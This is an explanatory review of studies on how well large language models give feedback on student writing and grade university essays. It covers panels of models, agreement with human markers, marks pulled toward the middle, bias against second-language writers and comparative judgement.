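Two sets of comments can be similar in average quality but differ in purpose. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort comments on paragraphs of student essays by their main purpose. Its chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.78. In one composition course, praise made up 27% of the teacher's comments on first drafts and 85% on final drafts. Praise never made up more than about 0.2% of the comments from any of the six models tested.

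This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Trento result. A long assessment can include some praise even if praise is never its main purpose. The composition course comparison also involved only one teacher, and some of the models were small or old. Still, if every model keeps pointing out faults in a finished essay, a panel will produce a longer list of them. The merging prompt should therefore state the stage of the work and how many points the student can realistically act on.

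### Length and knowing who wrote the comments

Model-assisted comments are often longer. In the economics trial, they averaged 286 words per essay, compared with 157 when the assistants worked alone. Jordan and colleagues' merged comments averaged 238 words, compared with 181 from a single prompt and 198 from people. Longer comments can contain more useful detail, so comparisons with brief human comments may partly measure effort. Length alone isn't enough, though. In Chen and colleagues' study, the assistant with the longest comments averaged 83 words a comment and scored slightly below the assistants' average.

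Students may also tire of the comments. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, collected 2,988 appraisals from 283 Estonian students. The students found AI feedback helpful more often than not, but about a tenth found it unhelpful, and more so towards the end of the semester.

Students can't always tell whether a teacher or a model wrote a comment. In a small German study that Chen and colleagues describe, 13 of the 22 students who guessed were right, which is consistent with chance. Students rated the teacher's and the model's feedback about equally when they didn't know the source. But *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) cites research in which students found equivalent feedback less credible and lower in quality when they knew it came from AI.

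## How closely model scores match those of trained human graders

Agreement between language models and people on essay scores ranges from no better than chance to almost perfect, depending on the study. Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of essay scoring from January 2022 to August 2025. In the 38 that reported quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Most of these studies had values above 0.30, but many fell short of 0.70, the level that researchers at the testing organisation ETS prefer for scoring software. Another 22 studies reported correlations from 0.05 to 0.91. Li and colleagues didn't calculate an overall average because the studies reported their results in such different ways.

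Reporting habits explain some of the spread. A study may try dozens of combinations of model and prompt, then publish the best result, the average or the whole range. Li and colleagues note that computer scientists often concentrate on improving a model and may report only its best performance. In one study they reviewed, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 across models, prompts and collections of essays.

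The studies also mostly tested older models on one type of writing. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of them, GPT-3.5 in 22, Claude in five and Gemini in three. Fifty-five studies used essays from language learning, and only seven used essays that tested knowledge of a subject such as physics. Agreement tended to be higher on large public collections of essays than on ordinary classroom assignments, so a university can't assume the better results would apply to its own courses.

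### The OpRaise project

The largest recent test on university work comes from OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge. In it, 125 psychology students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan University volunteered 761 assignments they had submitted for their degrees between 2022 and 2025. Staff had already marked them in the usual way, out of 100. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them again in March 2026. Newer models have since replaced all three.

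The first results came out in May 2026 in OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*. The October 2026 paper by Corsi and colleagues, used in earlier sections, covers the same experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. They share the 761 assignments, the models and the main funder, and all seven researchers on the paper belong to the OpRaise team.

According to the summary of the May report, the models and the human markers agreed on the degree class for 35% to 65% of assignments. The classes are first (70 and above), upper second (60 to 69), lower second (50 to 59), third (40 to 49) and fail. The report's results table gives more exact figures for the three models combined: 35% at Manchester Met, 53% at Nottingham and 63% at Cambridge. These cover all 761 assignments, including 153 that the researchers had used to choose the prompts. Corsi and colleagues tested the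 models on only the other 608, which is fairer, but the results hardly changed.

### Twenty-seven prompts and a panel of three

Corsi and colleagues built 27 prompts by combining three choices, each with three options.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Marking criteria | None; a line on each degree class plus the names of the criteria; the university's full rubric |
| Guidance on the spread of marks | None; the share of earlier work in each degree class; the same shares plus a warning against bunching marks in the middle |
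| Procedure | Give a mark directly; judge each criterion first; choose a degree class first |

Each model graded the 153 assignments with all 27 prompts, and the prompt that produced the smallest errors was kept for that model. None of the three chosen prompts contained the full rubric. GPT-5.4 did best with the short descriptions, and the other two did best with no descriptions, although Gemini's prompt named the criteria. The full rubric made Gemini's marks worse by 1.3 points on average and made almost no difference to the other two. The warning against bunching didn't improve any model's accuracy.

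This was a true panel, since several models marked the same work and a rule combined their marks. However, the models didn't share a rubric, so the results may not carry over to a panel that does. Corsi and colleagues also gave the models no graded examples, because they wanted to test them as most staff would use them.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments tested | 106 | 138 | 364 |
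| Claude Opus 4.6, QWK | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, QWK | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, QWK | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Panel, QWK | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Panel, same degree class as human | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Panel, average gap from human mark | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

The panel's mark here is a weighted mean that gives more weight to models with smaller errors on the 153 assignments. An unweighted mean did equally well. The median did worse, and so did choosing the mark to which the models together assigned the highest probability.

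The panel was not significantly better than the best single model at any university. But the best model varied by university, and averaging the models' scores avoids the risk of choosing a poor one. For example, a university might have chosen GPT-5.4 because of its results at Cambridge, but it had the lowest QWK of any model at the other two universities.

### Compared with giving everyone the same mark

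The degree-class figures are less impressive when compared with the results of giving every student an upper second without reading the work. At Cambridge, this would have matched the human class for 53% of the test assignments, the share with human marks in the 60s, while the panel matched 63%. At Manchester Met, it would have matched 36%, slightly more than the panel's 35%. At Nottingham, it would have matched about half, judging by the assignments used to choose the prompts, compared with the panel's 53%. All three models' prompts included the share of earlier work in each class, so the models had the information they needed to use this strategy.

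The panel's ranking of students partly agreed with the human ranking, with rank correlations of 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester Met. Giving everyone the same mark would produce no ranking. Degree class is also a crude measure of agreement. These universities allow only 62, 65 and 68 as marks in the 60s, but the panel's averages could fall anywhere. A panel mark of 59.9 therefore counted as a miss if the human mark was 62, while a panel mark of 60 counted as a match for a 68.

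Some of the panel's marks differed from the human ones simply because the panel was more severe, by 2.3 to 2.7 marks on average. Corsi and colleagues showed that this is easy to correct. They used the 153 assignments to calculate a correction of 3.9 marks for Claude. Adding it to all of Claude's marks on the other assignments cut the average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7 and raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. They also tried stretching Claude's marks to match the spread of the human ones. This raised QWK further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6 because stretching the marks also enlarges the mistakes, so choosing a correction by QWK alone would have led to larger errors.

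### Compared with a second human marker

Each assignment had one human mark, checked through the university's normal moderation, so the study can't show how often a second marker would have agreed. Corsi and colleagues instead compare the panel with the older British correlations between markers mentioned earlier, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The panel's rank correlation is well within that range at Cambridge, at the bottom of it at Nottingham, and below it at Manchester Met.

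The errors can also be compared with those of an imaginary second marker. If two people's marks have the same average and the same standard deviation $s$, and correlate at $r$, the typical gap between them (the root mean square) is

$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

| Typical gap from the human mark | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 7.3 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Second marker, correlation 0.7 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
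| Second marker, correlation 0.5 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Average mark for everyone | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.2 |

The panel's marks were closer to the human marks than those of a second marker with a correlation of 0.5 would be. At Cambridge, they were nearly as close as those of a second marker with a correlation of 0.7. Real markers also differ in severity, which would make the gaps between their marks larger.

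But the last two rows show the same error for a person who reads every essay and agrees with a colleague at 0.5 as for someone who gives the whole class the average mark. Measures of error favour graders who keep their marks close to the average, as all three models did. The panel's marks were about 12 too high for work that people had failed or given a third, and about 12 too low for work they had given a first.

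A second human marker would produce a milder version of this pattern. An exceptionally high mark is often partly due to a generous marker, so a second marker will tend to give a lower one. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.7 and are equally spread out, two essays that one marker places 10 marks apart will be 7 marks apart, on average, in the other's marking. With a correlation of 0.47, the bottom of the British range, the gap would be 4.7 marks. In the models' marks it was only 2.5 to 3, so noise in the human marks is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

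### Agreement inside the panel

The three models agreed with one another much more than with the human graders. Krippendorff's alpha among the models was 0.77 across all the test assignments. It was highest, at 0.79, at Manchester Met, where the panel matched the human marks worst.

OpRaise found that at least two of the three models chose the same degree class for more than 99% of assignments, but all three agreed on only 56%. A majority vote would therefore almost always produce a class, and an arbitrating model used only when there was no majority would rarely be needed.

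The three models' marks were all too high or all too low on 63% of assignments, compared with an expected 19% if their errors had been independent. Corsi and colleagues found that, after allowing for the human mark, the errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. By the earlier formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent graders.

That may slightly overstate the panel's shared errors, because mistakes in the human marks also count as shared errors. A second human mark for each assignment would help to separate the human graders' mistakes from the models'.

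### Two versions of ChatGPT on bioscience essays

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, a study led from Cardiff University, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant without combining their marks. Each model marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, including content, organisation and presentation, and fixed weights turned the seven marks into an overall mark out of 100. The researchers picked the essays from a pool of 450 so that weak and strong work was well represented. Only one academic had marked each essay, so the study has no measure of agreement between human markers.

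The researchers tried four ways of prompting. The table shows how far each model's average overall mark was from the human average of 66.1. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the difference when the two models' marks are averaged.

| Information for the model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and essay only | +1.2 | −3.6 | −1.2 |
| The same, with all essays in one chat | +7.1 | +7.3 | +7.2 |
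| Human marks as guidance | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Human marks and comments | +5.2 | +2 to +4 | +3.6 to +4.6 |

With only the rubric and the essay, one model was slightly lenient and the other severe, so averaging their marks would have removed some of the bias. When the models graded all the essays in one long chat, both became lenient by the same amount, so averaging would not have helped. GPT-5.1's average was 11 marks higher in the long chat, although the rubric and essays were the same. Kay and colleagues suspect that the models adjusted their standards as they went along, but they didn't check whether marks rose from the first essay to the last.

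Model and human marks differed much more on individual essays than on average. The models' overall marks ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it, and their marks for organisation ranged from 37 below to 40 above. Randomness accounts for little of this, because when the models marked 15 essays five times each, their overall marks typically varied by only about 2 points.

Kay and colleagues also estimated that a model would give about 66 to an essay that humans marked at 50, and about 67 to one they marked at 80. Averaging two such models wouldn't separate those essays any better, so a panel would need at least one member that could tell them apart.

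Some of the disagreement must come from the human marks, because each essay's mark depended on one person's judgement. Kay and colleagues recommend that future studies use a consensus of several markers.

### Five models on Italian projects

Agreement between model and human scores was weakest in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025), which used 67 projects by master's students in psychology at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Milan. Each student had to write 2,500 to 3,000 words in Italian proposing a new way to improve people's well-being. Two human raters scored every project for coherence, originality, pertinence and feasibility, with a maximum total of 30.

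GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 3.1 and DeepSeek Prover v2 then scored each project three times. DeepSeek Prover v2 was an odd choice because DeepSeek built it to prove mathematical theorems. The models' QWKs with the human scores were between −0.04 and 0.02, so none agreed with the human graders noticeably better than chance.

| Grader | Average total | Standard deviation | Rank correlation with human total |
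|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 26.3 | 2.2 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 0.6 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek Prover v2 | 26.8 | 0.6 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 25.6 | 0.8 | −0.03 |
| Average of the five (estimate) | 27.7 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

Gaggioli and colleagues didn't combine the models' scores, so the last row is an estimate of how a panel would have done, based on the averages and spreads of the models' scores and the correlations between them. The panel would have scored the projects about 1.3 points too high and ranked them in an order almost unrelated to the human graders'. Subtracting the 1.3 points would have left a typical error of about 2.2, the same as a teacher would get by giving all 67 students the average mark.

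DeepSeek's average score was within half a point of the human average, but it ranked the student work no better than chance. Judged by averages alone, it would have looked like the best model.

Two things limit what can be concluded from these results. Half of the human totals were between 25 and 28, so there were few clear differences for a model to detect. Two people graded each project, but nobody recorded which grader gave which score, so Gaggioli and colleagues couldn't calculate how well the two agreed. If the graders disagreed about which projects were better, no model could have matched them closely.

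Each model also ranked the projects inconsistently across its own three sets of total scores. Kendall's W measures how similar several rankings are, from 0 to 1, and three random rankings average 0.33. The highest W for any model was 0.42, though frequent ties may have lowered the figures. When a model gives nearly every project a 29, a one-point change on one criterion can move a student far up or down the ranking.

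### Which studies have a human benchmark

| Study | Models | Human grades for each piece | Agreement between people | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpRaise | Panel of three | One moderated mark | Not measured | QWK 0.34–0.61 for the panel |
| Kay and colleagues | Two, side by side | One | Not measured | Overall marks from 24 below to 21 above |
| Gaggioli and colleagues | Five, side by side | Two | Unknown, records missing | QWK −0.04 to 0.02 |
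| Xiong and colleagues | One | Two | QWK 0.94–0.96 | QWK 0.81–0.89 with the best prompt |

Only the last row, from the school stories in an earlier section, allows a direct comparison with agreement between human graders. The model fell short there, even though its agreement was by far the highest in the table. A much lower figure can match human agreement when the graders themselves disagree. At Trento, most of the models agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another. Baumartz and colleagues could replace one rater with a well-chosen model on most criteria without reducing the group's agreement.

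A single human mark also limits how high a model's correlation can go. Suppose two markers' correlation is $\rho$, and a perfect grader always gives the score that a very large group of such markers would average. That grader's correlation with any one marker would be only

$$\sqrt{\rho}$$

The limit is 0.85 if $\rho$ is 0.72 and 0.69 if $\rho$ is 0.47. The panel's correlation at Cambridge was 0.68, so its grading could have been either close to perfect or mediocre, depending on how reliable Cambridge's marking is.

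### Why the results differ

How closely model scores match human ones may depend on the type of task. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026), GPT-5 and a human marker had a concordance of 0.81 on questions tied to a syllabus. This is strong agreement, because concordance is a form of correlation that also falls if one grader is harsher or uses a narrower range of marks. Answers to such questions usually contain particular points that a marker can look for, whereas an essay that is supposed to show originality has fewer of them.

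Within OpRaise, however, the type of assignment made little difference to the size of the panel's errors. At Manchester Met, the average error was between 7.7 and 9.1 marks for all four common types, including essays, research reports and reflective pieces, and the differences weren't significant. But the panel was harsher on some types than others, marking research reports 6 marks too low on average and essays only 1.4 too low. A single severity correction for a whole degree course would therefore be too small for some assignments and too large for others.

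The range of student quality affects agreement statistics such as QWK, even when the size of the errors stays the same. The panel's average gap was 5.2 marks at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but its QWK was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham. The human marks were closer together at Nottingham, with a standard deviation of 7.0 compared with 9.0 at Cambridge, and this lowers QWK, as in the earlier example of the two invented classes.

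Manchester Met doesn't fit that explanation, because it had the widest spread of marks and the lowest agreement. It had more very good and very bad work, which the models marked badly at every university. Corsi and colleagues adjusted for the mix of degree classes at each university and found that it accounted for only 0.4 of the 3.1-mark difference in average error between Manchester Met and Cambridge. Even on assignments with human marks in the 60s, the panel was off by 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

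It is unclear what accounts for the rest. The Cambridge assignments were all exam essays, while those from Manchester Met were coursework, and the students' writing and the marking conventions may also have differed. Another possibility is that the human marks at Manchester Met were less consistent, in which case a better model wouldn't help much. Having a second person mark even 50 of the assignments blind would give some idea of how consistent the marks are.

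Evidence on rubrics conflicts. Li and colleagues noticed higher agreement in studies that supplied detailed rubrics and examples, but the full rubrics in OpRaise didn't help. Kay and colleagues point to rubrics that separate levels with words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding", which experienced markers learn to interpret and models may not. University rubrics also have to cover many assignments, so they can't list what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A rubric written for a single task, like the one for the school stories, gives a model more specific guidance.

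How often graders match exactly depends heavily on the scale. On a four-point rubric, even a careless grader will often give the same score as the human. On the Cambridge assignments, GPT-5.4 gave the same mark as the human 32% of the time and the panel did so only 9% of the time, although their average errors were almost the same. The panel's fractional averages rarely landed on a permitted mark. Rounding them to the nearest permitted mark would probably remove most of this difference.

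Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually agreed with human graders better than GPT-3.5 did. Later improvements are harder to see. GPT-5.1 Instant compressed the range of marks at Cardiff, as GPT-4o did, and OpRaise's 2026 models had lower QWKs than some models from 2023 and 2024 had on public essay collections. The work was different and probably harder to mark, so the lower QWKs don't mean the newer models are worse. To measure progress, researchers would need to run old and new models on the same assignments, and few have done so with university essays.

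Changing models can also change which prompt works best. In OpRaise, Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. The prompt that worked best for Gemini overall ranked 18th out of 27 at Cambridge. Some of that difference in ranking will have been due to chance, because the comparison included just 27 Cambridge assignments. A university that wanted to choose its own prompt would need a larger sample of marked work.

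## Whether the scores measure what the rubric describes

Validity depends on what people conclude from a score and what they do with it. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) treats validity as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. Close agreement between a panel and human graders supports only some of these inferences.

### From the text to a decision

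The first step in the chain, from the student's text to the criterion score, fails if the score depends on something the criterion doesn't mention, such as the length of a lesson plan, or doesn't reflect something the criterion does mention. Williamson points out that, without further evidence, nobody could tell whether a model had based its mark on only the first half of an answer.

At Trento, each group redesigned only one lesson, so even a perfectly graded plan is weak evidence of how well one member would reflect on a different lesson. Adding models to the panel doesn't fix this, because they all grade the same plan. Suppose a student's performance typically varies by 8 marks between tasks, and a grader's error is typically 6 marks. A score from one task and one grader then has a typical error of √(8² + 6²) = 10 marks as a measure of the student's ability. A panel that made no grading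 errors would reduce this to 8 marks, but averaging two tasks, each graded by one ordinary grader, would reduce it to 7.1.

The last step is from ability to a decision, such as a pass or a fail. Sunkavalli tried a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 on the Brazilian practice essays. Of these essays, 56% passed with the human graders but failed with Nova Lite, a cheap Amazon model that grades severely. Correcting for severity using 100 human-graded essays reduced this share to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed with the model and failed with the humans.

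### Marks pulled towards the middle

Central tendency, the clustering of scores near the middle of the scale, is the best-documented problem with the panel's scores. In the OpRaise study of psychology assignments, Corsi and colleagues found that the size and direction of the scoring errors depended heavily on the human mark.

| Human mark | Average error of machine marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
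| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

All three models gave strong work lower marks than humans did and weak work higher marks. The marks in the next table are invented but close to what the study's results would predict for two essays that a human marked at 75 and 50.

| | Human mark 75 | Human mark 50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 63 | 56 | 7 |
| Model B | 65 | 58 | 7 |
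| Model C | 64 | 57 | 7 |
| Panel's mean and median | 64 | 57 | 7 |

The models are never more than 2 marks apart on an essay, which makes the panel look very reliable. But it gives 64 and 57 to two essays that should get 75 and 50, so a 25-mark gap shrinks to 7 and a first becomes an upper second. The panel is 2 marks too severe on average, but adding 2 marks to each score would still leave the better essay 9 marks too low and the weaker one 9 marks too high. Restoring the 25-mark gap would mean multiplying the differences between essays by about 3.6, which would also increase a separate 2-mark misjudgement to about 7.

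Averaging can't solve the problem because the panel inherits the average of its members' compression. If model $j$ gives an essay with human mark $h$ an average of $a_j + b_j h$, then the mean of $k$ models is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_j a_j + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_j b_j\right)h$$

A value of $b_j$ below 1 means that the model understates differences between essays. Corsi and colleagues' three models had values of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25, and the panel had 0.27. To offset this, a panel would need other models that exaggerate differences. Severity is easier to offset because harsh and lenient models can cancel each other out.

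Random error in a single human mark makes compression look larger than it is. Sunkavalli avoided this by grouping essays by one trained rater's scores, then comparing the models with a second rater. All 11 models still compressed the scores on two of the four sets of American school essays. A third set showed no such pattern, and on the set with the longest narratives the typical model spread the scores out instead. Compression therefore depends on the assignment, but on the two sets where it appeared, any panel of those models would have compressed the scores too.

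### Length, vocabulary and sentence structure

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including its length, range of vocabulary, readability and language errors. Human marks correlated reliably with five of these features, and the panel's marks with 20. The researchers then reduced the features to six underlying dimensions. Together with the student's university, these dimensions accounted for 11.1% of the variation in human marks and 38.5% of the variation in the panel's marks.

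Human marks varied much more overall than the panel's, so the same influence made up a smaller share of their variation. The difference in shares therefore doesn't mean that surface features had more than three times as much influence on the panel. A rough calculation from the spread of the marks suggests that the features and the university accounted for typical differences of about 3.5 marks in both the human and the panel marks. Length and density of information had a slightly larger effect on the human marks, and richness of vocabulary had a slightly larger one on the panel's. The main difference in kind was that sentence complexity and readability helped to predict the panel's marks but had no detectable relationship with the human ones.

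So the models may underweight other qualities more than they overweight these. Some of the remaining variation in human marks presumably reflects the quality of the argument, though some must be error. The study is also correlational, and students who understand a subject well may write longer and more varied essays.

The features and the university accounted for 32% to 36.5% of the variation in individual models' marks and for slightly more of the variation in the panel's marks, because averaging removes random errors but keeps the patterns that models share. Students who expect a model to grade them may also write to suit it.

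### One impression for several criteria

The halo effect can distort the separate criterion scores even if the total is reasonable. Sunkavalli's main analysis suggested that models might be more prone to it than trained people, but it compared models on Brazilian essays with people on American ones. When both scored the same two sets of American essays on the same criteria, the models showed less of it. On the measure described earlier, the models' median halo effect was 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the second set, the models' median was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because these figures change a lot with the method of calculation.

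A panel can make the halo effect stronger while making the scores more accurate. Suppose a general impression of the essay causes 30% of the variance in a model's errors on each criterion, so that its errors on any two criteria correlate at 0.30. Suppose also that different models' impressions correlate at 0.75 and the rest of their errors are independent. Averaging three models roughly halves the error variance but raises the correlation between criteria to 0.52, because averaging removes most of the independent error variance and little of the variance from the general impression.

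Having a different model grade each criterion would instead lower the correlation to about 0.23 in this example. A simpler remedy is to grade each criterion in a separate call, which roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's test of cheap models.

### Reflection, originality and specialist argument

Models tend to match people less well when a criterion requires judgement about ideas. In Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), models' rankings of 771 answers to university physics questions correlated with human rankings at more than 0.6. DeepSeek's ranking of physics essays, described earlier, correlated with the human ranking at only about 0.1. Five models also failed to match human scores on the Milan psychology projects, where originality was one of the four criteria.

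One possible cause is that models give credit for understanding that a student hasn't shown. Researchers at the University of Georgia tested Mixtral, an older model, on school science answers about heat. If a student mentioned a rise in temperature, Mixtral tended to credit the student with also knowing that the particles would move faster. Its accuracy was 33.5% without a human-written rubric and just over 50% with one. Newer models should do better, but Claude Code made a similar mistake in 2026 when it gave credit for the right vocabulary in answers about texture maps.

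Models don't always do best on mechanical criteria. Kucia and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B agreed with human graders more closely on the cohesion of English learners' essays (quadratic weighted kappa of 0.57) than on their grammar (0.20). Much of the difference arose because the model scored grammar about a point too low on a scale from 1 to 5.

An ordinary panel is poorly suited to grading unusual work. If only one of seven models gives an original argument the high score it deserves, that score barely raises the mean and doesn't change the median or majority vote.

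### Second-language writers and dialects

If a model gives lower scores for non-native phrasing, its scores for critical reflection partly measure command of English. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote answers to 20 essay questions in standard academic English. They made three altered versions of each answer, intended to have the same content. Two open models from 2024 scored every version out of 10, with instructions to ignore grammar, style and informal language.

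| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 | −1.55 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 | −1.13 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.45 |

Jadhav and colleagues included Qwen partly because its training data covered more languages. Qwen's penalties were smaller than the other model's but in the same direction, so a panel of the two would still have penalised these writers. The same changes had little effect on scores for mathematics and programming. Some of the penalty in essays may be deserved, since an argument can lose precision when someone rewrites it in slang.

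Results from real essays are harder to interpret. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested one specially trained model on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test, by speakers of 11 languages. The model's scores differed systematically by first language, even among essays that human raters had placed in the same proficiency band. There were only three bands, so the language groups may really have differed in proficiency within each band.

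Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, compared the score gap between English learners and other students under human and machine scoring. They found no bias when a system was trained on science answers from about 1,000 or 30,000 English learners, but possible bias when it was trained on answers from only about 200.

Central tendency can make this kind of comparison misleading. Suppose humans mark second-language writers 4 points lower on average, and a panel does the same. If the panel compresses marks as much as OpRaise's did, it should have reduced the gap to about 1 point, so it must be marking second-language writers about 3 points lower than other students with the same human mark. Williamson describes a better check, which compares groups after adjusting for an estimate of their true human score.

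None of these experiments tested a dialect of English. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) cites research which found that models favour standard academic English, but this finding doesn't establish how many marks a speaker of another variety would lose.

### Essays written by a model

Students who submit model-written text may score higher because model graders favor it. In the data science projects discussed earlier, the bias was toward a model's own work. A panel reduces the effect of that bias, but not of a bias toward model-written prose that all its members share.

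Model-written work can score highly without the grader being at fault. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed a Korean study in which three literature and language students scored essays against a 100-point rubric. The 24 essays by models averaged 18 points more than the six by students. All three readers gave every model-written essay full marks for spelling. The student essays came first or joint first on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, though the readers agreed only weakly on these criteria.

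The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only six student essays. But if a rubric gives many points for qualities that models produce easily, even perfect graders will give model-written essays high totals. Changing the rubric would address this better than adding graders.

### The same faults in human grades

Human grades are also affected by length, fluency and general impressions, so disagreement with a person doesn't prove that a model is wrong. In Kucia and colleagues' largest collection of school essays, length correlated at 0.71 with the human scores and at 0.47 with those of Llama 3.1 70B. If the human raters overvalued length, some of the disagreement reflects better grading by the model. In a collection of English learners' essays, the pattern was reversed, with correlations of 0.18 for the humans and 0.33 for the model. Longer essays often contain more ideas, so neither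 result shows whether the humans or the model graded more accurately.

What counts as evidence depends on what someone claims for the panel. Williamson lists four possible relationships between machine and human marks:

- The machine predicts the mark a person would give, by whatever means.
- It complements human judgement by assessing some qualities better and others worse.
- It replicates human marking, including its faults.
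- It improves on human marking.

Agreement with human marks supports only the claim that the panel can predict those marks. A university that wants to claim its panel is fairer or more accurate than its staff needs a test on which the panel could do better than the staff.

### Controlled edits

Researchers can change one feature of an essay, leave the rest alone, and know whether the score should change without asking a human to grade the new version. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) did this with 545 short answers about situations such as a dispute between the leaders of a group project. In their system, GPT-5 models identified relevant features of each answer, and a formula fitted to human ratings converted these features into a score from 1 to 5 that was not supposed to depend on writing quality.

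| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Scenario restated, making the answer 77% longer | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 |
| Simpler wording, about six school grades easier to read | 3.00 |
| Answer swapped with one about a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding and spelling made little difference to the scores, while irrelevant answers lost a lot of marks, as they should. This is encouraging evidence that models don't have to reward length or sophisticated prose. However, both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and the result may not apply to a panel that only receives a rubric in a prompt. They also didn't test non-native phrasing, which lowered marks in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment.

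Changing only one feature of an essay is difficult. *Inside the Scorer* (2026) used Llama 3.3 to worsen one quality of an essay at a time. In one example, the version with worse spelling and punctuation also lost some capital letters, which a model might treat as a sign of poor grammar.

A useful test would be to remove a group's reasons for its changes from one of the Trento plans but keep the polished style. The score for critical reflection should then fall sharply. If it stays the same with every model, the models' scores agree but measure something other than reflection.

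### Expert consensus

A consensus of several experts is a better reference than one person's mark, especially if it allows for their severity. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does this for second-language writing with 12 raters and a Rasch model, which separates a student's ability from the severity of the raters. In the simplest case, a yes-or-no criterion, the probability of a yes is

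$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-\tau-\lambda}}{1+e^{\theta-\tau-\lambda}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's ability, $\tau$ is the difficulty of the criterion and $\lambda$ is the rater's severity. If $\theta$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 0, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has an 82% chance of giving a yes, and a harsh rater with a severity of 0.5 has a 62% chance. The fair score is the expected score from a rater of average severity, who has a 73% chance of giving a yes.

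Using the consensus of 12 raters corrects for an unlucky choice of rater, but not for a bias they all share. If they all prefer fluent writing, fluent work will get higher consensus scores.

### Comparative judgement

In comparative judgement, a statistical model turns many choices between pairs of essays into a scale. The formula is usually much like the one above, with the other essay's quality in place of $\tau + \lambda$. A judge's general severity doesn't matter, because it applies equally to both essays.

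No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, first had models give each piece a mark, but found that they made baffling errors. In 2025 it switched to having them compare pieces with each other. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils in the first three years of English secondary school. Teachers made 133,983 choices, and the scale built mainly from AI judgements agreed with 83% of them. Schools Week reported that the figure was 81% in the company's first trial, compared with 87% agreement between human judges in an earlier assessment.

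Most of the disagreements were minor. Half were over pieces no more than 15 points apart on a scale that runs from about 300 to 700, and only 324 involved a gap of more than 80 points. No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that the company and its schools reviewed the largest disagreements in four earlier assessments and blamed human error for all of them. *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, also from the company, attributes most of these errors to bias against poor handwriting.

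This is some of the best evidence that a model can be right when a teacher is wrong. But the company sells the service, and reviewing only disagreements can't reveal mistakes that the teachers and the AI both made. The models also had trouble with handwriting. No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) acknowledges that the AI sometimes improves a pupil's writing while transcribing it, so the judging model may give credit for sense that wasn't in the original.

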